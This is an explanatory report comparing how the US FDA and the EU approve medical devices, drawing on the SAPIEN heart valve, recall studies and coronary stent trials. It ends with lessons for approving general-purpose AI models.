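# Risk-benefit and conformity-based approval for general-purpose AI: lessons from medical devices

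## Two ways to approve a medical device

Medical devices range from bandages and stethoscopes to pacemakers and artificial heart valves. Both the United States and the European Union require an examination of the riskier kinds before sale, but in different ways. In the US, a federal agency called the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses risk-benefit approval for the highest-risk devices. It permits them only after judging from evidence that their benefits outweigh their risks for a stated use. The EU uses conformity assessment, which checks that a product and its maker meet requirements set in advance by law. For riskier devices, an outside organisation does the checking, usually a private one that the manufacturer pays. A device that passes carries the CE mark and can be sold in every member state.

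The American test dates from a 1976 act of Congress. Europe's main rules came in a 1993 directive, which a stricter 2017 regulation has since replaced. The Edwards SAPIEN heart valve went through both systems in their older form. It replaces the aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart, and has a steel frame and leaflets of cow tissue. A doctor compresses it onto a balloon to about the thickness of a pencil, threads it up from an artery in the leg and expands it inside the diseased valve, which spares the patient open-heart surgery.

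### The valve at the FDA

American law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only follow ordinary rules, such as those on registration and labelling. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III is for devices that support life, matter greatly for preventing impairment of health or carry a potentially unreasonable risk, when regulators do not know enough to rely on the other controls. A wholly new kind of device starts out in Class III by default. To sell a Class III device, the manufacturer normally needs premarket approval (PMA) from the FDA, which requires evidence of safety and effectiveness.

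Since 1976, the U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* has required the FDA to weigh "any probable benefit to health" from using a device against "any probable risk of injury or illness". The FDA does this for the patients and conditions on the label, so the result depends heavily on the intended use, meaning the purpose the manufacturer states for the product. Well-controlled investigations by qualified experts must normally show that the device is effective, though the FDA may accept other valid scientific evidence. A manufacturer can ask the FDA beforehand what evidence will be enough, and the written answer binds the agency unless following it could be contrary to public health.

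The evidence for the SAPIEN took years to gather. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2011), the first small study stopped after five patients, by which time three had died, two valves had moved out of place and one patient had had a stroke. The manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, changed the device and the study design and started a training programme. A second feasibility study followed, and then the main trial. Between May 2007 and March 2009, doctors at 27 sites in the US, Canada and Germany enrolled 358 patients with a severely narrowed aortic valve. All were too ill for open surgery, meaning that two surgeons and a cardiologist put the chance of death or serious irreversible harm from an operation above 50%. Half the patients, chosen at random, got the new valve, and the rest got standard care, which for most meant having the old valve stretched with a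 balloon.

After a year, 69.3% of the valve group were alive, compared with 50.3% of the other group. But 11.2% of the valve group had had a stroke, compared with 4.5%, and more than half had bleeding or damage to blood vessels, compared with 14%. For every hundred patients, about 19 more survived the year with the valve, and about seven more had a stroke. Someone has to judge whether the extra survival justifies the added harm for these patients, given their other treatment options, because no technical requirement settles that question.

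The FDA took the question to an advisory panel of outside experts in July 2011. Such panels include non-voting representatives of consumers and of industry, and the manufacturer may address the meeting. The ten voting members voted 7 to 3 that there was reasonable assurance the valve was safe, and 9 to 1 that there was reasonable assurance it was effective. They then voted 9 to 0, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks. At least two of the three members who voted no on safety therefore still judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

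A panel only advises; the FDA makes the decision and has to give its reasons if it departs from the panel's view. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States and the European Union?* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012) describes a set of 38 applications in which the FDA approved two devices that the panel had recommended against. The FDA approved the SAPIEN on 2 November 2011, for inoperable patients only and for delivery through the leg only. As conditions of approval, it required Edwards to follow the surviving trial patients for up to five years and to run a new study, planned for 1,100 patients, of strokes and of how surgical teams learned the procedure.

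The manufacturer pays for the trials and pays the FDA a user fee towards the cost of review. The full cost is hard to establish. In one industry-funded survey, companies put the total cost of a PMA device at $94 million, including $75 million for activities related to FDA approval, but Kramer and colleagues thought that few legitimate conclusions could be drawn from such surveys.

The public gets a 38-page summary with the trial design, the death and stroke counts, the panel's votes and the agency's own doubts. For example, the FDA noted that the valve's long-term effect on mortality and overall effect on quality of life were unknown. But the FDA does not generally publish the documents behind a rejected application, except those released with the papers for a panel meeting.

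### The same valve in Europe

In Europe, no public authority had to approve the valve before it went on sale. *Council Directive 93/42/EEC of 14 June 1993 concerning medical devices* (Council of the European Communities, 1993) governed the process and left the first steps to the manufacturer. Edwards had to define the valve's intended purpose, the European term for intended use, and assign the valve to one of four risk classes. The directive takes the intended purpose from the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. It places implants in contact with the heart in the highest class, Class III.

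The device then had to meet the essential requirements, a list of general demands in the directive's first annex. Designers had to remove or reduce risks as far as possible, then protect against those they could not remove, for instance with alarms, and then tell users about any that remained. The device also had to perform as its manufacturer intended. To show that it met these requirements, the manufacturer compiled a technical file with the design, risk analysis, test reports and clinical data.

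For a Class III device, the manufacturer submits its file to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products. The state can withdraw the authorisation, but the manufacturer chooses a body in whichever country it likes, pays it, and agrees a timetable with it. *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices* (Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister, 2014) reports about 75 notified bodies in 2014. The chosen body can review the manufacturer's whole quality system together with the design, or it can examine a specimen of the product and then check that production matches it. If satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the device, with the body's identification number next to it.

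From that moment, member states may not obstruct the sale of the device. National authorities can stop a clinical trial of a high-risk implant before it begins, within 60 days of being notified. Otherwise, they act mostly after a device is on the market. An authority that finds a device may endanger patients even when doctors use it properly must withdraw or restrict the device and inform the European Commission.

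Edwards Lifesciences (2007) announced the SAPIEN's CE mark on 5 September 2007, four months after the first patient entered the American trial and over four years before the FDA approved the valve. The company said doctors had by then implanted almost 500 of the valves in trials and feasibility studies in Europe, the US and Canada. It did not say which notified body had issued the certificate or what results that body had seen. *The Next Revolution*, a review of catheter valves, attributes the mark to improved results from registries, which are ongoing records of treated patients, usually without a comparison group.

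We cannot say much more than that with confidence, because the file is not public. The directive required everyone involved to keep information confidential. After a 2007 amendment, it made exceptions for who had registered a device, what warnings had gone out to users, and what a certificate contained, but not for the clinical data. Kramer and colleagues report that researchers asked the makers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in the UK for the data behind the devices and details of the safety problems, and four makers provided this information.

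Wild and colleagues used the evidence in Austrian assessments of new hospital procedures as a stand-in for what notified bodies had seen. Austria's health ministry commissions these assessments before it agrees to pay for a procedure, often soon after the CE mark. For catheter aortic valves, the assessors had ten case series in 2008, each with between 8 and 86 patients and no control group. The 2011 update was the first to include a randomised trial, the American one with 358 patients. The stand-in is imperfect because a notified body may have seen unpublished data that the Austrian assessors did not, or may have had to decide before some of the case series were finished.

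The FDA did not think that further use in Europe had supplied the missing evidence. By the time of the American decision, Edwards estimated that 7,054 valves had been implanted commercially, over half of them in patients enrolled in a trial or registry. The FDA found the European results "very difficult to interpret" because surgeons had not had to confirm that the patients were inoperable, and nobody had followed a similar group without the valve.

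### 510(k) clearance

Kramer and colleagues put the share of newly marketed devices that go through full premarket approval, as the SAPIEN did in the US, at about 1%. About two-thirds are exempt from formal FDA evaluation. Most of the rest go through 510(k) clearance (named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act), the FDA's route for devices shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

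Suppose a company wants to sell a new infusion pump. It picks a pump already on sale, called the predicate, and argues that the two are equivalent. Under the U.S. Code, they must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the company must also show that the new pump is as safe and effective as a legally marketed one and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can ask for clinical data where it thinks them necessary, but only the minimum needed to support a finding of equivalence.

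Clearance is therefore closer to a comparison than to a weighing of risk and benefit. The company has to show that the pump is no worse than an older product, not that it does patients more good than harm. The older product may have had little scrutiny itself. It may have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, and the chain can run back to devices that were on sale before 28 May 1976 and so had no premarket test to pass. The law rules out a predicate that the FDA has removed from the market or that a court has found misbranded or adulterated, but not one that its maker withdrew voluntarily.

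If a new kind of device has no predicate but its risk is low to moderate, the company can ask the FDA to place it in Class I or II instead of seeking a PMA. Once the FDA does so, the device can serve as a predicate for others.

The FDA also cleared devices in Class III, the highest-risk class, by comparison. According to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, it cleared 228 Class III submissions through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007. That was more than the number it approved through original PMA applications, the route to a first full approval, which was about 170 of 217 (78%) over the same years.

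Approval rates are a poor guide to how strict either route is. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* reports that in 2015 the FDA approved 98% of the PMAs it had accepted for review, and found 85% of accepted 510(k) devices substantially equivalent. The PMA figure leaves out much of the filtering, which happens earlier, in the trial. Symplicity, a catheter system for treating high blood pressure, had held a CE mark since 2008, but its 535-patient American trial failed in 2014 and the approval process was suspended.

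### Harmonised standards, and how far the two labels hold

Europe's essential requirements are broad. They require manufacturers to reduce risk "as far as possible", for example, but do not specify how much a heart valve may leak. European technical standards called harmonised standards supply that detail. The European Commission requests a standard, one or both of two private-law bodies (CEN and Cenelec) write it, and the Commission publishes the reference in its official journal. If a manufacturer meets the standard, member states "shall presume compliance" with the requirements it covers. Using standards is voluntary, but a manufacturer that does not use them must prove compliance another way. The presumption can also fail, because a member state that finds a device dangerous may attribute the danger to shortcomings in the standard.

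Standards are just as much a part of American practice. The FDA keeps a list of those it recognises, and a manufacturer can declare conformity to them in its application. Edwards tested the SAPIEN against ISO 5840, an international heart valve standard that sets minimum opening sizes and limits on backflow. The valves still met those requirements after 200 million cycles in a wear machine, or about five years of heartbeats. In an appendix to its guidance on weighing benefit and risk, the FDA explains how this weighing relates to ISO 14971, the standard for managing medical device risks.

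Engineers could write a standard like ISO 5840 because they had long experience of how replacement valves wear, leak and break. The standard is a good check for those failures, but wear testing did not reveal the strokes that patients had.

European law contains a risk-benefit test. The directive's first essential requirement allows only "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient". This test had been in the directive since 1993, and a 2007 amendment reworded the surrounding paragraph but kept the test, so it applied to the SAPIEN. A separate clause in the same annex requires any side-effect to be an acceptable risk when weighed against the performance the maker intends. The two tests differ because a valve can open and close exactly as its maker intends without prolonging the patient's life.

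Like the United States, Europe allowed comparison with older products. The directive let manufacturers rely on clinical data from a similar device if they could demonstrate equivalence. *Gaps in the evidence underpinning high-risk medical devices in Europe at market entry* cites a French Senate report stating that 90% of the devices on the French market had obtained their CE mark this way.

The labels "risk-benefit" and "conformity" therefore make the legal tests sound more different than they are. In law, both systems weigh risk, rely on standards and judge a product against its manufacturer's stated purpose. For a device like the SAPIEN, the larger differences were in procedure. In the United States, a public agency made the decision after reviewing a randomised trial, and most of its reasoning was public. In Europe, a body chosen by the manufacturer made the decision, using evidence that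 outsiders have had to reconstruct.

### From devices to general-purpose models

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Neither system for approving devices was designed for such a product. The SAPIEN's intended use fits in one sentence naming the disease, the patients and how the valve is inserted, and the American trial and the European file could both start from it. The developer of a general-purpose model can describe some uses and forbid others, but it cannot list them all. There are also few agreed standards for such models, and none as well established as ISO 5840. A regulator weighing benefit against risk would first have to decide which uses to consider, and an examiner checking conformity would need requirements, which someone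 would have to know how to write. Whether either approach can work for frontier models, or a combination would work better, depends partly on how well each has worked for devices.

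## Speed and recalls: 309 devices in Europe and the United States

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) is the most direct comparison so far of how devices fared after the European and US systems let them onto the market. It covered 309 devices that had received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010. Devices that reached Europe first later had far more safety alerts and recalls than those that reached the United States first. It is harder to say how much of the difference is due to the regulators, because companies choose where to launch and recalls are only an indirect sign of harm.

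### The 309 devices

Europe had no public register of approved devices, so Hwang and colleagues built a list from press releases, company announcements and commercial databases. The list had 245 devices for the heart and blood vessels, 36 for bones and joints and 28 for the nervous system. They then searched American, British and German records up to January 2016 for signs of problems with the devices. These signs included recalls, safety notices and software upgrades to fix faults, according to the science news site TechNewsLit (2016). In one case, a system that helped the heart pump shut down without warning.

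The FDA also approved or cleared 206 of the devices, 77 of them before Europe did and 129 after. The other 103 had no American approval at all. Hwang and colleagues put these 103 together with the 129, which gave 232 "EU-first" devices to set against 77 "US-first" ones. Of the EU-first devices, 62 had an alert or recall, or 26.7%. Of the US-first devices, 11 did, or 14.3%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a raw ratio of about 1.9. (NeuroNews International's *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA* gives the unadjusted ratio as 2.1, a little more than the counts yield.)

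The raw ratio doesn't adjust for time on the market, though a device sold for ten years had twice as long to have an alert as one sold for five. It also doesn't adjust for differences in what the devices were for. The team therefore used a Cox model, a standard method for data on how long it takes until something happens. Among devices that have had no alert up to a given time, the model compares how fast first alerts arrive in each group, and the result is called a hazard ratio. The team's models also adjusted for medical field, regulatory pathway and company size.

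After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 2.9, meaning that at any given time an EU-first device was almost three times as likely as a comparable US-first device to have its first alert or recall. For recalls alone, the hazard ratio was 4.6.

The adjusted figure is much higher than 1.9 mainly because of the adjustment. The change of measure explains only a little of the increase, since the raw counts would give a hazard ratio of about 2.0 if both groups had been on sale equally long. On balance, the EU-first devices must have had less time on the market, or more of the characteristics associated with fewer alerts, so the raw counts understated their relative risk.

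The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 1.4 to 6.2. It is wide because the US-first group had only 11 devices with alerts or recalls. Four more would have cut the raw ratio from 1.9 to 1.4.

### Who is in each group

The 103 devices without American approval complicate the comparison because some of their makers may never have applied to the FDA, while others may have applied and failed. Both happened among the 27 heart and blood vessel devices that Wild and colleagues studied. Twelve had neither American approval nor the FDA's permission for a trial. For another four, the FDA had refused approval, or the application or trial had stopped over doubts about safety or effectiveness. When a device fails in Europe, the FDA deserves credit for keeping it out if it had turned the device down, but not if the maker never applied.

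The raw count of 62 covers both devices approved only in the EU and the 129 that later reached the American market. The Cox model had a separate term for the EU-only devices, so under the usual interpretation, the 2.9 figure describes only the 129. The 2.9 figure is more useful because all 129 devices eventually satisfied both systems.

The sample has no matching group of devices sold only in the United States, because Hwang and colleagues started from CE marks. If the FDA approved a device and it failed before its maker took it to Europe, it could not appear on their list. Every US-first device in the sample had therefore lasted long enough for its maker to launch it in Europe too, which makes the group look safer than American approvals as a whole. The Boston Consulting Group's *Regulation and Access to Innovative Medical Technologies* (2012) counted 85 devices sold only in the United States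 among 387 premarket approvals between 2000 and 2011. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because the team probably missed some problems with devices sold only in Europe, which could show up only in the British or German records.

The biggest difficulty is that devices were not randomly assigned to a launch market. Hwang and colleagues interpret their result as evidence that products are riskier when companies introduce them earlier in development. If so, a company that has to run a large trial for the FDA may find and fix a fault before launch, and the delay under the American rules would make devices safer. But companies may also launch their more experimental devices in Europe first, in which case the same devices might have had as many problems under either system. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

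### How much sooner Europe approved devices

*Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, an article on the heart medicine news site TCTMD, reports the approval gaps in the same study. The median gap was 36.3 months for devices that needed a new PMA in the United States and one month for those that went through 510(k) clearance.

This is close to what Kramer and colleagues found four years earlier, when they reviewed 20 studies and reports on the two systems. Their main source on speed was a report by BCG and the California Healthcare Institute, whose member companies supplied the data. It covered 46 devices that needed full premarket approval (PMA), which reached Europe about three years earlier on average. Devices that went through 510(k) reached Europe about four months earlier, and by 2010 the difference was down to 18 days. When the FDA had not asked for new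 clinical data, it was often faster, clearing 65 of 105 such products before Europe did. The long delay therefore affected mainly the small share of devices that need PMA. Even among those, the FDA was faster for the orthopaedic devices in Hwang and colleagues' sample, according to OrthoBuzz (2016), an orthopaedics blog.

The report by BCG and the institute also said that the lag for PMA devices had grown from 1.2 years in 2004 to 3.9 years in 2010. These averages cover only five devices in 2004 and three in 2010, too few to show a sharp decline in American performance. With three devices, a single application that takes three years longer than the others raises the average by a year. Kramer and colleagues also objected that the report used means instead of medians, and calendar days instead of the days the FDA spent on review.

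Kramer and colleagues contrast the 3.9 years with a figure the FDA had given Congress, an average of 1.2 years to approve high-risk devices in 2010. But the two numbers appear to measure different things. The FDA's seems to be the time an application spent at the agency, whereas the 3.9 years is how far American approval trailed European approval. Both can be true of the same device if its maker applies to the FDA 2.7 years after getting the CE mark.

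Larger samples give better evidence on the lag. BCG's 2012 report found approval dates for 172 PMA devices. A conference abstract, *Pre-marketing Authorization of New Medical Devices in the European Union and the United States*, had dates for 201 new devices, 85% of which reached Europe first. *Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024) has the most recent figures, taken from the marketing histories that the FDA publishes with each approval.

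| Source | Devices | Gap between approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Kramer and colleagues, citing the consultant Ralph Jugo | 23 devices from FDA panel meetings, 2002–2007 | mean 3.5 years |
| BCG | 172 PMA devices, 2000–2011 | mean 3.6 years, median 2.9 |
| *Pre-marketing Authorization* | 201 new devices | mean 2.6 years, median 2.4 |
| Hwang and colleagues | devices needing a new PMA, CE-marked 2005–2010 | median 3.0 years |
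| Kadakia and colleagues | 121 PMA devices launched abroad first, 2013–2023 | median 5.1 years |

The last row does not prove that the gap has widened. It leaves out devices launched first in the United States, whose inclusion would lower the median, and it counts first launches in any foreign country, not only in Europe.

Much of the gap comes before the FDA has an application to review. BCG put the average FDA review at 20.4 months, which leaves about 22 months of the nearly 43-month lag before the company applied. In Kadakia and colleagues' sample, the median review took just under a year. Companies spend the time before applying on running trials and agreeing their design with the FDA, and some also apply later because they choose to start with Europe. Manufacturers told BCG that the FDA was often unsure what evidence it wanted and sometimes asked for more after a trial had begun. Clearer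 requirements would save some of that time, but a trial that follows patients for a year would still take more than a year. Similarly, if an AI regulator demanded long trials of each frontier model, hiring more reviewers would do little to shorten the wait, and a three-year lag would last longer than a model's time at the frontier.

Patients also wait for a device after its approval, because a health system or insurer usually has to agree to pay for it. Two FDA officials, Basu and Hassenplug, made this argument in defense of their agency in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, they conceded that Europe reviews devices faster, but found that American patients waited no longer than patients in Germany, France, Italy and Britain once they included the time until payers covered a device. Citeline's *FDA: Factoring In Reimbursement*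 adds that the American wait was about the same as in Britain and Italy and shorter than in France and Germany.

Earlier access helps patients only if the device works, and doctors often could not tell whether it did. Hwang and colleagues classed 75 of their 309 devices as major innovations, for example because they used new technology or were for a new group of patients. Five years after approval, the results of the main trial had appeared in a journal for only 37% of these. BCG gives examples of what patients can lose through a delay, such as access to a telescope implanted in the eye for end-stage macular degeneration, which Europe approved 18 months before the United States. Weighing such losses against the harm that a delay prevents requires data on patients' health, which economists have since used in a study of coronary stents.

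### What recalls measure

Recalls are the usual measure of device safety because regulators publish them. The FDA sorts them by severity. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) defines a Class I recall, the most serious kind, as one where there is a reasonable probability that the device "will cause serious adverse health consequences or death". (For devices themselves, Class I is the lowest-risk class.) A Class II recall generally means temporary or reversible harm. Many recalls are corrections, such as a new label or a software update, and the device stays in use. Kramer and colleagues report that only 140 of 3,510 American recalls between 2005 and 2009 were in the most serious group.

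Most serious American recalls involve devices cleared through 510(k). In one study in Kramer and colleagues' review, these devices accounted for 80 of 113 serious recalls (71%) between 2005 and 2009, and in another they accounted for 95 of 118. MedTech Dive reports a share of about 71% for heart devices under serious recall between 2013 and 2022. These figures may suggest that 510(k), the lighter route, lets more dangerous products through.

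The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, seemed to find the opposite in a study paid for by AdvaMed, the American device makers' trade association. High-priority recalls, as a share of the devices that reached the market through each route, were 0.85% for PMA and 0.16% for 510(k). The rate was about five times as high for PMA, which has the stricter test.

Both findings can be true because devices with 510(k) clearance far outnumber those with premarket approval (PMA). In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed every device that entered the American market by either route between 2008 and 2017. They counted 28,246 510(k) devices and 310 PMA devices, or about 91 to one. By the end of 2019, makers had recalled 3,012 of the first group and 84 of the second. So 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), although the chance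 of a recall was 10.7% for a 510(k) device and 27.1% for a PMA device. For the most serious recalls, the hazard ratio for PMA devices relative to 510(k) devices was 7.3.

This does not mean that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous. PMA devices such as pacemakers are inherently riskier than 510(k) devices such as powered wheelchairs. The FDA also orders post-approval studies more often for PMA devices, and these studies uncover problems. Measuring the effect of the stricter test would require knowing how the same pacemaker would have performed without it.

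The choice of denominator can change a recall rate more than tenfold. Manufacturers can modify a PMA device by filing a supplement to the original approval, and *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* counts 10,766 supplements for 373 devices, or about 29 each. Dubin and colleagues counted only original approvals and found a Class I recall risk of about 6% over nine years. An earlier study they discuss counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices and found a risk of 0.45%. They think it probably included supplements, which would have lowered the rate.

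Results for 510(k) devices vary in the same way. Ralph Hall of the University of Minnesota calculated that 99.6% of 510(k) submissions had led to no serious safety recall. William Maisel counted recalls of every severity and followed devices over time, and he found that 7.4% had a recall within five years. Defenders and critics of 510(k) could therefore each accurately quote a figure that supports their view.

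A recall also depends on someone noticing a problem. Kramer and colleagues describe the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The wires fractured more often than expected and were recalled in October 2007, three years after approval and three months after doctors published a series of cases. By then, the FDA had received 679 reports about the wire but had not identified the fault, partly because the reports varied in quality and were lost among a far larger number about other devices.

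In *Frequency of safety signals from scientific reports, manufactures, registers, and other sources*, Ren, Hoogervorst and colleagues (2025) tested how much regulators' notices miss. They randomly selected 30 CE-marked hip and knee implants and searched four kinds of source for warnings about them. They found at least one warning for 21 implants. National registries, which record how often surgeons have to replace an implant, had flagged 18. Notices on the websites of 13 countries' regulators covered only seven, and nearly half of the distinct notices concerned a wrong label. Many of the registry warnings were about particular combinations of hip parts rather than single products. Still, someone who relied on regulators' notices alone would have missed two-thirds of the implants with a known warning, and for several others would have learned only that a label was wrong.

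A country with good surveillance can therefore have more recalls than one with poor surveillance, even if their devices are equally safe. This problem affects simple comparisons of European and American totals, but Hwang and colleagues partly avoided it by searching the same three countries' records for every device.

### The claim that recall totals were equal

*EU Medical Device Approval Safety Assessment* (Davis, Gilbertson and Goodall, 2011), a BCG report that AdvaMed also paid for, made that comparison. It concluded that Europe and the United States each had about 21 serious recalls a year between 2005 and 2009, so earlier approval in Europe did not seem to make patients less safe.

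The American number was a count from the FDA's database. Europe had no such database, so the European number was an estimate. The team started from 849 safety notices in Britain, Germany, Switzerland and Ireland. They dropped diagnostic tests and radiology equipment, judged the severity of the rest and kept 85 that seemed both serious and actual recalls. Where a product had also been recalled in America, they used the FDA's rating instead of their own, which lowered 27 ratings and raised five, leaving 63 recalls. Authorities in 24 European countries had filed 1,412 safety reports over the period, so the team multiplied 63 by 1,412/849, or 1.66, and got 105 recalls in five years, or 21 a year.

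The scaling assumes that the unread reports contained serious recalls at the same rate as those the team had read, and that these were new cases. Neither assumption is certain. Several countries may report the same fault, and the team could remove duplicates only from the notices it had read, so the scaling may have counted some recalls twice. If authorities in other countries heard about fewer of the problems that occurred there, the estimate would be too low instead. Without the step that used the FDA's ratings, the estimate would have been about 28 a year. Using one regulator's scale for both Europe and the United States was reasonable, but the team could correct only the notices that had an American counterpart.

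Even two totals of exactly 21 would not show equal safety, because the number of devices on sale in Europe was unknown. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that this ruled out a comparison of recall rates. In FDAnews' *Skeptics Question Report Finding Recall Parity in EU, US*, Goodall said that people believed Europe had more devices on the market. If so, equal totals would mean a lower recall rate per device in Europe, but the data are also consistent with Europe missing more of its failures.

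The evidence in a dispute the following year had a similar gap. The FDA published a list of 12 devices, or types of device, that Europe had approved and the United States had not, and that had proved unsafe or ineffective. BCG replied that 12 cases over two decades amounted to less than 2% of approvals. The FDA's list shows that the American system sometimes kept bad devices out, but not how often it did so or how many good devices it delayed.

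Kramer and colleagues concluded in 2012 that it was unclear whether the American or the European approach produced better patient outcomes. All but one of their 20 sources dealt with the FDA, and they found almost no rigorous data on Europe apart from a few studies of approval times. The secrecy of notified bodies was a main reason for this lack of data. Hwang and colleagues' study, on which Kesselheim also worked, supplied some of the missing data, but it counted alerts and recalls, not deaths, injuries or lives saved.

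### Studies since 2016

Nobody seems to have repeated Hwang and colleagues' comparison on a newer set of devices. The nearest thing is Kadakia and colleagues' study of 230 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. Companies had launched 184 of them abroad first and 46 in the United States first. After FDA approval, 31.5% of the first group and 19.6% of the second had a recall, a ratio of 1.6. (The paper ends by citing Hwang and colleagues among studies that found greater risks in US-first devices. They found the reverse.)

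All 230 devices had passed the same American review before any of the recalls, so weaker checks in Europe cannot easily explain the difference. With only 46 US-first devices, it may be due to chance. It may also reflect device type, since three-quarters of the devices launched abroad first were implants, compared with half of the US-first devices. US-first launches also became more common over the decade, so those devices had on average less time to be recalled. If devices launched abroad first have more recalls even among FDA-approved devices, then some of the gap that Hwang and colleagues found probably comes from which devices companies take to Europe first. They adjusted for medical field and regulatory pathway, but not for whether a device was an implant.

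Newer American data also show how much premarket approval misses. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) followed 193 devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had had a serious recall, a category broader than Class I, and 10.4% had had a Class I recall. The median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years, whereas the main trials had typically followed patients for six to nine months. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reported that few features of a device or its trial predicted a serious recall. Class I recalls, however, were least common among devices tested against a control group treated at the same time.

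The FDA had ordered further studies of some of these devices as a condition of approval, and 40.0% of those devices had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of the rest. Either the FDA had picked out the riskier devices or the extra studies uncovered more faults. In both cases, the higher recall rate would suggest that the regulator was doing its job.

Repeating the transatlantic comparison today would still mean assembling much of the European data by hand. For *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators*, Ren, Baruffini and colleagues (2026) had to write software to collect notices from the separate websites of national regulators, 14 of them in the EU. They gathered 956 notices from 20 countries and had 121 left after removing duplicates. The largest share of the 956, 23%, came from the United States.

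## Coronary stents: what longer testing cost and gained

Recall counts leave out the patients who benefit from a good device and those still waiting for one. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to value both the risk and the wait for coronary stents. They estimated that between 2004 and 2013, European patients would have gained from longer trials before stents went on sale, and that the United States required about the right amount of testing.

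A stent is a small tube of metal mesh. A cardiologist threads it into a heart artery narrowed by fatty deposits and expands it to hold the artery open. Bare-metal stents reached the American market in 1994. Drug-eluting stents, which have a coating that releases a drug to limit the growth of scar tissue, followed in 2003. Both kinds are in Class III, the highest risk class, in Europe and the United States.

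### Two markets for the same device

The data came from a market research firm that surveyed 372 hospitals in the United States and 416 in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain. For each month, the firm recorded how many of each stent a hospital used, what it paid for them, and how many patients had an angiography, the examination that comes before a stent. This let Grennan and Town see how often doctors chose a particular stent, a rival or no stent. They collected trial results separately, from journals, conference abstracts, press releases and product catalogues.

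| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents on sale at some point, 2004–2013 | 21 | 109 |
| Average number on sale at one time | 11 | 39 |
| Share with a published trial before entry | 85.7% | 20.1% |
| Median number of patients, where a trial was published | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total length of trials, where published | 28 months | 19 months |

The 20.1% counts only published trials, and notified bodies may have seen others.

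Stents sold in both markets reached Europe 10 months earlier on average, or 17 months earlier for drug-eluting stents. The lag for high-risk devices in general is much longer, at about three years. Most of the additional trial time was spent recruiting patients. The typical trial followed each patient for 12 months in both places, but a trial with 1,300 patients takes longer to recruit than one with 280.

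About four-fifths of the European stents never reached the United States, but they made up only 23% of the stents European doctors used. Many were niche products, such as those for small or branching arteries.

### European doctors and American trials

Only some of the stents on sale in Europe were also going through trials for FDA approval. European cardiologists could follow the American results in journals and at the large annual conferences. If the trials were informative, doctors' use of the stents in those trials should have changed as results came in, while their use of the other stents should not have changed in the same way.

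Usage of new stents was about equally unpredictable whether or not they were in American trials. On Grennan and Town's measure of how widely usage varied, stents in trials started at 0.89 and the others at 0.99. Two years later, the figures were 0.39 and 0.84. Typical use of the stents in trials, relative to the number of patients who got no stent, rose to 2.7 times its starting level. Grennan and Town interpret this as doctors becoming more willing to use a stent once they were surer of its quality.

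The simple comparison is weaker than it sounds. Use of the other stents rose by about half on Grennan and Town's own figures, though they describe it as flat. Between the first month and the 24th, the differences between the two groups in usage and variability are small enough that chance could explain them. Their full statistical model, which uses all the months, gives clearer evidence that doctors learned from the trials.

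Trial results could also reduce a stent's use. CoStar, a new design that Johnson & Johnson had acquired, did well in small early studies. In the large trial for the FDA, it was less effective than existing stents, and its share of the European market collapsed. The company had paid for the trial without knowing how it would turn out, so even a device's maker may not know how good it is before a large trial.

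Grennan and Town tested other explanations. One was that companies that run American trials are better at marketing. If so, the same pattern should appear for the balloons that cardiologists use to widen arteries, which face similar rules in Europe and the United States, but it did not. Another was that doctors had learned from their own experience with popular stents, but the pattern was nearly identical among stents that started with similar levels of use.

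Europe therefore benefited from tests it did not require. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had lowered its requirements to the European level, total surplus in Europe would have fallen by 6.4%. Total surplus is the value of stents to patients beyond what hospitals pay for them, plus the makers' profits.

### How the model finds the best trial length

In the model, a doctor picks the stent with the best expected result for the patient, after subtracting something for price and something for uncertainty. A trial reduces the uncertainty. With Grennan and Town's estimates filled in and rounded, the relationship is:

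1/σ² = 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6 × T

Here σ is the uncertainty about a new stent's quality, and T is the number of months of American-style trial beyond what Europe requires. The 10.4 reflects what doctors know from how much stents vary in general, the 18.8 is what they learn from the European tests, and each further month of trial adds 1.6. Doctors therefore learn as much from the European tests as from almost 12 months of American-style trial.

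One additional year of trial cuts the variance, σ², by 40%, but a second additional year cuts it by only another 17% of its original value.

Each month of trials also delays patients' access to a new stent by a month and, according to an industry survey, costs the maker about $1.6 million. Some makers would give up because of the expense, but predicting which ones was too complex, so Grennan and Town calculated two extremes. In the first, the expense deters no one. In the second, each maker bears the expense and assumes all its rivals will enter the market anyway, so more makers give up than would in reality. With a 12-month trial requirement, 76 new stents enter the market over the decade in the first case and 32 in the second.

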